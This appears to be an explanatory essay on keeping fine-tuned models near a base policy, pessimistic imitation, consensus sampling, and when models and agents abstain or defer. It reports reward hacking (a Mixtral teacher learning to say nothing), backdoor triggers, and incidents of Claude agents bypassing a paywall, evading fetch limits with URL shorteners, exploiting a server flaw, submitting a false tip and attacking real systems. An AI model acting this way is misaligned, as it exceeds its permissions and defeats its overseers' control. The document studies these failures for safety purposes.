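The KL penalty keeps a fine-tuned language model close to its base policy, but the base policy is only a prediction of what people would write. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio, Marcus Hutter and Stuart Russell argue that a model can stay close to such a prediction and still do things that people never would. They propose using Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic imitator as the base policy, so that the model asks for help when the imitator leaves it no acceptable action. Today's language models already decline some questions and ask for clarification, though they use much cruder rules, and their results give some idea of how much capability is lost by deferring.

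### Close to the imitator, far from the people

Suppose a mentor never picks action C, but an imitator trained on a limited record can't rule C out and gives it a probability of 1 percent. Imitation learning makes the KL divergence of the mentor from the imitator small, and here it can be as low as 0.01 nats (the unit of divergence with natural logarithms). The KL penalty controls the policy's divergence from the imitator, which is zero if the policy copies the imitator exactly. But that policy's divergence from the mentor is infinite, because it sometimes takes an action the mentor never takes. This last divergence is the one that matters for safety, and neither imitation learning nor the KL penalty controls it.

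A 1 percent chance of C may be tolerable in itself, but an optimiser can cause trouble by searching for such possibilities and exploiting them. In the earlier lamp example, the lamp had always been green, and the mentor takes A, B and C 80, 16 and 4 percent of the time. When the lamp turns red, the imitator has no record of the mentor under a red lamp, so it assigns a one-in-a-million probability to the hypothesis that the mentor will now pick C every time. A fine-tuned policy that overrates C then picks it 100 times in a row.

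If the imitator gave no probability to the mentor changing habits, each C would add ln 25, or 3.22 nats, to the penalty, for a total of 322 nats over the whole series. If it instead gives a one-in-a-million prior probability to the hypothesis that the mentor has switched, the total is at most ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, however long the series lasts. After five Cs, the probability of that hypothesis reaches about 91 percent and the imitator predicts C itself from then on, so the policy incurs almost the entire penalty at the start.

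The general theorem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* concerns a Bayesian imitator that considers every computable model of the mentor, with a prior weight that halves for each extra bit of program length. For any event E that has never happened, each model has a twin that makes the same predictions until E occurs and then follows a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward. Data recorded before E cannot distinguish a model from its twin, so if the twin's program is Δ bits longer, the twins together hold at least 2^−Δ of the weight. A policy that waits for E and then pursues nearly maximal reward therefore diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats, from then on.

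Δ is the sum of four program lengths: a description of the reward, a description of E, a number that sets how close to the maximum the policy aims, and a small constant for the search code. None of these lengths depends on how the mentor would behave after E. The twins here are models of the mentor and make the imitator permissive, whereas the twins in Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem were world-models and made the agent cautious.

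More data barely helps. As the record grows, the simplest event that has not yet occurred becomes more complex, which raises Δ. But Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Other distance measures can be worse than KL divergence. Total variation distance is the amount of probability that one policy would have to move to match another. With a limit of 0.1 on it, a policy could take a forbidden action a tenth of the time even if the base policy matched the mentor exactly. The paper proves that under such a limit, only actions that maximise the flawed reward become more likely. A finite KL divergence at least prevents the policy from taking actions to which the base policy gives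 zero probability.

The argument depends on two premises that the theorem doesn't prove. The first is that nearly maximal reward is dangerous, which the paper takes from earlier work on flawed rewards and on agents that gain control over their own reward. The second is that real networks resemble the ideal Bayesian imitator, which nobody can run. The second is easier to test, since it implies that a language model should not readily rule out simple behaviour, even behaviour that people almost never show.

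### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues tested this in 2024 with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that was then close to the state of the art. They fine-tuned an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, while the unmodified Mixtral played the student. Mixtral was also the base policy. After each of the student's replies, a small classifier rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received the rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

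Developers usually apply a fixed KL penalty per token. The experimenters couldn't get this to work, because the reward outweighed the penalty once the agent found a good strategy, and a heavier penalty kept it from learning at all. They instead built a network that can't exceed a set divergence over the whole conversation, and gradually raised this limit to either 10 or 20 nats. A limit of 10 nats is enough for the agent to do something that the base policy would do once in about 22,000 conversations, and 20 nats is enough for something it would do once in about 485 million.

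With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier rated each empty reply as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. Silence earns more in total because silent exchanges are shorter, so more of them fit in a conversation. Suppose an ordinary exchange takes 40 tokens and earns 0.9, while a silent one takes eight tokens and earns 0.5. A conversation has room for six ordinary exchanges, which earn 5.4 in total, or 32 silent ones, which earn 16. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more exchanges in. With 10 nats, it couldn't change the spacing or make every reply empty, but it still used most of its budget to move towards silence.

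As in the lamp example, the agent incurred the penalty for the change early. Once a transcript contained a few empty turns, Mixtral predicted more of them, so staying silent added almost no further penalty.

GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the less optimised of the two.

| Question to the judge | Base model against 10 nats | Base model against 20 nats | 10 nats against 20 nats |
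|---|---|---|---|
| Which teacher is better? | 84.7% | 88.7% | 82.3% |
| Which is more complex or unpredictable? | 71.0% | 96.0% | 85.7% |

Longer conversations with the same total budget were not safer, even though the divergence per token was smaller. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, since more of the conversation came after the switch. The paper advises developers to think about the total divergence. A penalty of 0.01 nats per token looks strict but adds up to 100 nats over a task of 10,000 tokens.

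The experimenters thought it implausible that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations would have a teacher repeatedly ignoring remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the 10-nat agent was more than 10 nats from the real teachers Mixtral imitates. They did not measure this, but their judgement about the data is reasonable.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is simple, but its simplicity doesn't come from maximising reward, so the result doesn't confirm that the policies with the highest reward are usually simple. The experimenters trained four agents with a KL limit of 10 nats and discarded one that had received too little reward, so the results describe agents that optimise well. Policies with a small KL divergence don't always behave badly. In the summarisation experiment of Xu and colleagues, the policy trained with an ordinary reward model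 and a KL penalty ended at a divergence of 9.2 and wrote fairly good summaries. A limit of 10 nats allows a bad policy, but whether training finds one depends on the reward.

### A base policy that rules out more

The remedy is to anchor the model to the pessimistic imitator, which assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible model of the mentor. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, this probability is never higher than the mentor's own. Lowering the base policy's probabilities can only raise another policy's KL divergence from it, so any policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within 10 nats of the mentor. The paper describes this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

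In the lamp example, the true model never assigns C a probability above 4 percent, so the penalty for 100 Cs in a row is at least 322 nats. If the mentor never picks C, the penalty for a single C is infinite.

The proof assumes that the true model stays in the plausible set, which requires the imitator to learn only from the mentor's actions, as in the original scheme. If the fine-tuned policy's own choices also counted as evidence, six Cs in a row would reduce the true model's weight to 0.4 percent, and with a plausibility threshold of τ = 0.01 the imitator would drop the true model from the set. A language model that predicts the next token from the whole transcript makes this mistake, because it treats the agent's earlier silence as evidence about the teacher.

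Even a guaranteed bound on divergence from the mentor can allow a policy to often do what the mentor almost never does. If the mentor would cause an event once in a billion runs, a policy within 10 nats of the mentor could cause it in about half of its runs. The bound would keep the policy's probability below 1 percent only if the mentor's were below about 10^−437. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly for actions that the mentor would never take, as was the imitator's other safety theorem.

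This protection has two drawbacks. First, the plausible models may disagree so much that no action is within the policy's budget. In the earlier example with two plausible models, the imitator gave A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.2, and deferred the rest of the time. A policy that always has to act must spread its full probability over A and B, which uses at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of the budget per decision. A 10-nat budget would run out after 14 decisions without any improvement. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues therefore let the policy decline to act, ideally by asking the mentor. The designer can score an interrupted run as zero, which encourages the policy to act whenever its budget allows.

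The earlier proof that deferral dies out covers an agent that only imitates. An optimiser may have reasons to enter unfamiliar situations, where the models disagree most, so its deferral rate could well be higher.

The second drawback is a limit on performance. Unlike a pure imitator, the optimised policy can beat its mentor, for instance by using its budget to take B more often. But a limit that excludes radically inhuman behaviour may also exclude very good strategies that no person would think of. The paper aims for "decently-superhuman" performance that avoids catastrophe, and it doesn't offer a way to reach the best performance possible. It measures neither drawback, because nobody had a version of the pessimistic imitator that could run on a language model.

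### Sampling only what several models would say

PEPO, from the previous section, applies the lowest-probability rule to a few policies trained on preference data. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, apply a similar rule to whole models that may come from different developers. Their algorithm takes k models, of which it assumes that at least s are safe without knowing which. It works as follows:

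1. It picks a model at random and draws an answer from it.
2. It calculates the probability that each of the k models gives this answer.
3. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all of them.
4. After a rejection it tries again, and after R rejections it abstains.

The three mentor models from the earlier example gave A, B and C probabilities of (0.8, 0.2, 0), (0.3, 0.7, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). With s = 2, the algorithm accepts A half of the time when it draws A, and B 45 percent of the time when it draws B. It never accepts C, because two models give C a probability of zero. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.35, so with R = 5 the algorithm abstains on about 12 percent of requests. With s = 1 and R = 1, it would return each answer with the lowest probability that any model gives it and abstain the rest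 of the time, just as Cohen and colleagues' imitator does with its plausible models. But with s = 1, an attacker who controls one model can force the system to abstain on everything.

Kalai and colleagues prove that, under any definition of "unsafe", the probability of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average probability for the s safest models. The method abstains if all R attempts fail, which has probability (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Raising R therefore makes abstention less likely but weakens the safety bound. They also prove that no other method gets a better tradeoff in the worst case.

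A small Z could be the practical obstacle. Two harmless models may phrase the same advice differently and give each other's exact wording almost no probability. If Z is 0.001, the system abstains 90 percent of the time with R = 100. Reducing that to 50 percent requires an R of about 693, which also multiplies the bound on risk by 693. The experiments use synthetic distributions and image generation, so they don't show how often such a system would abstain when generating ordinary text.

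The protection also requires the models to fail independently. An attacker would have to plant a hidden trigger in more than k − s of the models for it to work, but some known prompts for defeating safety training work on many models. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), argues that the method's security weakens sharply when an attacker controls the unsafe models, and proposes excluding models that appear unsafe on a given task.

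Unlike the original imitator, consensus sampling has no weights to update on evidence, and when it abstains, no mentor supplies an answer that would make the next abstention less likely. So there is no reason to expect its deferral rate to fall with use.

### What declining to answer costs

Most language models that decline to answer do so because of their training, not a formal rule. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions with one right answer each.

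| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

Measured against o4-mini, the newer model's capability cost is 2 percentage points of accuracy, and its error rate is 49 points lower. If the two models knew the same facts, the newer one would have gained about 2 points of accuracy by guessing on the 52 percent of questions where it abstained, so about 4 percent of its abstentions were needless. But they are different models, and some of the difference may come from something other than willingness to abstain.

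Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −x, the newer model comes out ahead whenever x is above 2/49, or about 0.04. Most benchmarks set x to zero, which puts o4-mini ahead. OpenAI argues that this scoring is a large part of why models invent facts. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring, while one that abstains never scores. The company wants the main benchmarks to penalise confident errors, because adding a few separate honesty tests wouldn't change what developers compete on.

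These figures describe small models from 2025 without much help. According to the same article, some models reach nearly 100 percent on SimpleQA. There is still reason to abstain on harder questions and on those that nobody can answer from the available information.

An abstention becomes a deferral if someone else answers the question. Suppose a librarian who is always right answers whatever gpt-5-thinking-mini declines. Together they get 74 percent right, and if each query to the librarian deducts 0.2 points, as before, they net 0.636 per question. Sending every question to the librarian would net 0.80. The model is right on only 46 percent of the questions it attempts, so letting it answer them makes sense only if the deduction per query is above 0.54. Its deferral rate of 52 percent is high compared with the robot experiments, but too low for any deduction below that threshold.

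Training can make the remaining answers far more reliable. With the scoring above, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is more than x/(1 + x), which is 50 percent for x = 1, 67 percent for x = 2 and 91 percent for x = 10. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained models with such penalties on logic puzzles about characters who either always lie or always tell the truth. With penalties of 1 and 2, the models declined 15 to 30 percent of the puzzles and got 95 to 99 percent of the others right. If the librarian were as good at puzzles, handing over only the declined ones would score higher than handing over all of them at any query price above 0.05.

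That still amounts to right answers on between 67 and 84 percent of all puzzles. How much capability is lost depends on how many of the declined puzzles the model would have solved. *Honesty over Accuracy* suggests recovering some of them by passing a declined puzzle to a model trained with a smaller penalty, or by asking the same model again, since its answers vary between attempts. Both reduce the loss from abstaining, but the second model has to be right about the hard puzzles, where its risk of error is highest.

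Deciding when to decline a question can be easier than answering it. OpenAI gives the example of a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can simply decline, whereas a model with some knowledge of Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

### Questions from an agent at work

An agent can also ask its user before continuing a task. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in about half a million sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than its users interrupted it.

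People with around ten sessions of experience interrupted the agent in about 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9 percent. A turn runs from the user's message to the agent's next stop, with a median length of about 45 seconds. If the study counted questions and interruptions the same way, the agent asked questions in more than roughly 5 to 9 percent of turns. But each turn can contain many actions, so the deferral rate per action would be much lower, and the rate per turn isn't comparable to the share of actions that human mentors performed in the robot experiments.

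The study sorted the agent's stops by reason. The most common were:

- to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent)
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21 percent)
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13 percent)
- to ask for missing credentials or access (12 percent)
- to get approval before acting (11 percent)

In 59 percent of the stops, the agent offers the user a choice, clarifies a request or seeks approval. These stops hand a decision to the user, so they are deferral in the sense used so far. In another 33 percent, the agent asks for information or access, which it may need even when it is sure what to do.

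The agent asks more questions on harder tasks, which suggests that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. But Anthropic warns that it may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments, and that product features affect how often it stops. Timing can matter a lot, as in CoinRun, where an agent asked at a steady rate but mostly in the wrong place. A fair test would need to compare the outcome after each question with the outcome the agent would have reached alone.

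A needless question takes the user's time and makes them switch attention. Under the burden formula from the robot studies, if answering takes as long as one action and each of the two attention switches takes as long as five, the question uses 11 actions' worth of the user's time. Users appear willing to accept some of this when they are watching the agent, but people often start an agent so they can do something else. A needless refusal can be worse, because the user loses the entire value of the task unless they try again.

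Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Deferral rates also fall in the theoretical work and in SafeDAgger, but the cause may be different here. A theoretical agent asks less because it has learned from its mentor's answers, whereas the models, the product and the staff's habits all changed during those months.

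People also supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. On the company's API, where other firms build their own agents, a person was involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones. The API figures are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes detected a person when there was none. An agent's decision to stop therefore matters most on complex tasks, where a person is less likely to be checking each action.

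### Going around instead of stopping

Declining a question changes nothing, but an agent in the middle of a task has often changed something already, and stopping would prevent it from reaching its goal. The agent may also be quite certain of how to continue but lack permission to do so, in which case a trigger based on uncertainty won't fire.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases of this kind. Claude worked around a website's restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Elsewhere, it used URL shorteners to get past limits in its page-fetching tool. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world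 impact.

Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* describes one such incident. A dashboard held aggregate vote counts from the state of Georgia, which are public but normally require payment to query. Claude requested a token for the dashboard and retrieved the counts without a person's approval. It didn't access or change any voter registration records. Asking the user would have taken perhaps a minute, and the user could have paid the fee or chosen another source.

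The sensitive form shows a different gap, because no error message or access restriction prompts the agent to ask a question. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had been told to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and on July 18 it submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. The agent needed to recognise without a prompt that a real police force would receive the form.

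Doubt doesn't always lead an agent to stop, either. In a separate set of incidents, Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic later edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. In some of the incidents, the models did try to stop the task. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. Still, the edited transcript shows that a model can state its uncertainty correctly and fail to act on it, a failure that a question-and-answer test would miss.

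These are all selected examples, so they don't show how often agents go around restrictions. Even a low rate per restriction can matter in long tasks. An agent that stops properly at 99 percent of restrictions will go around at least one in about 39 percent of tasks that contain 50 restrictions.

Training may encourage this for the same reason that it encourages guessing. If a developer scores only finished tasks, an agent that stops to ask about a fee gets no credit, while one that finds a way around it gets full credit. Penalising violations more than unfinished work would correspond to penalising wrong answers more than abstentions, but the developer would have to detect the violations without an answer key.

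A pessimistic base policy would address the problem differently. If the people the model imitates never bypass a fee, and one plausible model of them reflects this, the policy gives bypassing zero probability, and the agent has to find another way or ask. An ordinary language model offers no such assurance, since its training text includes many people describing workarounds. Developers can also enforce particular limits outside the model, and Kanchwala reports that Anthropic has added safeguards to block similar actions. Such a block works whether or not the model is uncertain, but it covers only the restrictions that someone has thought to list. It also stops legitimate work unless the agent can ask a person to lift it.
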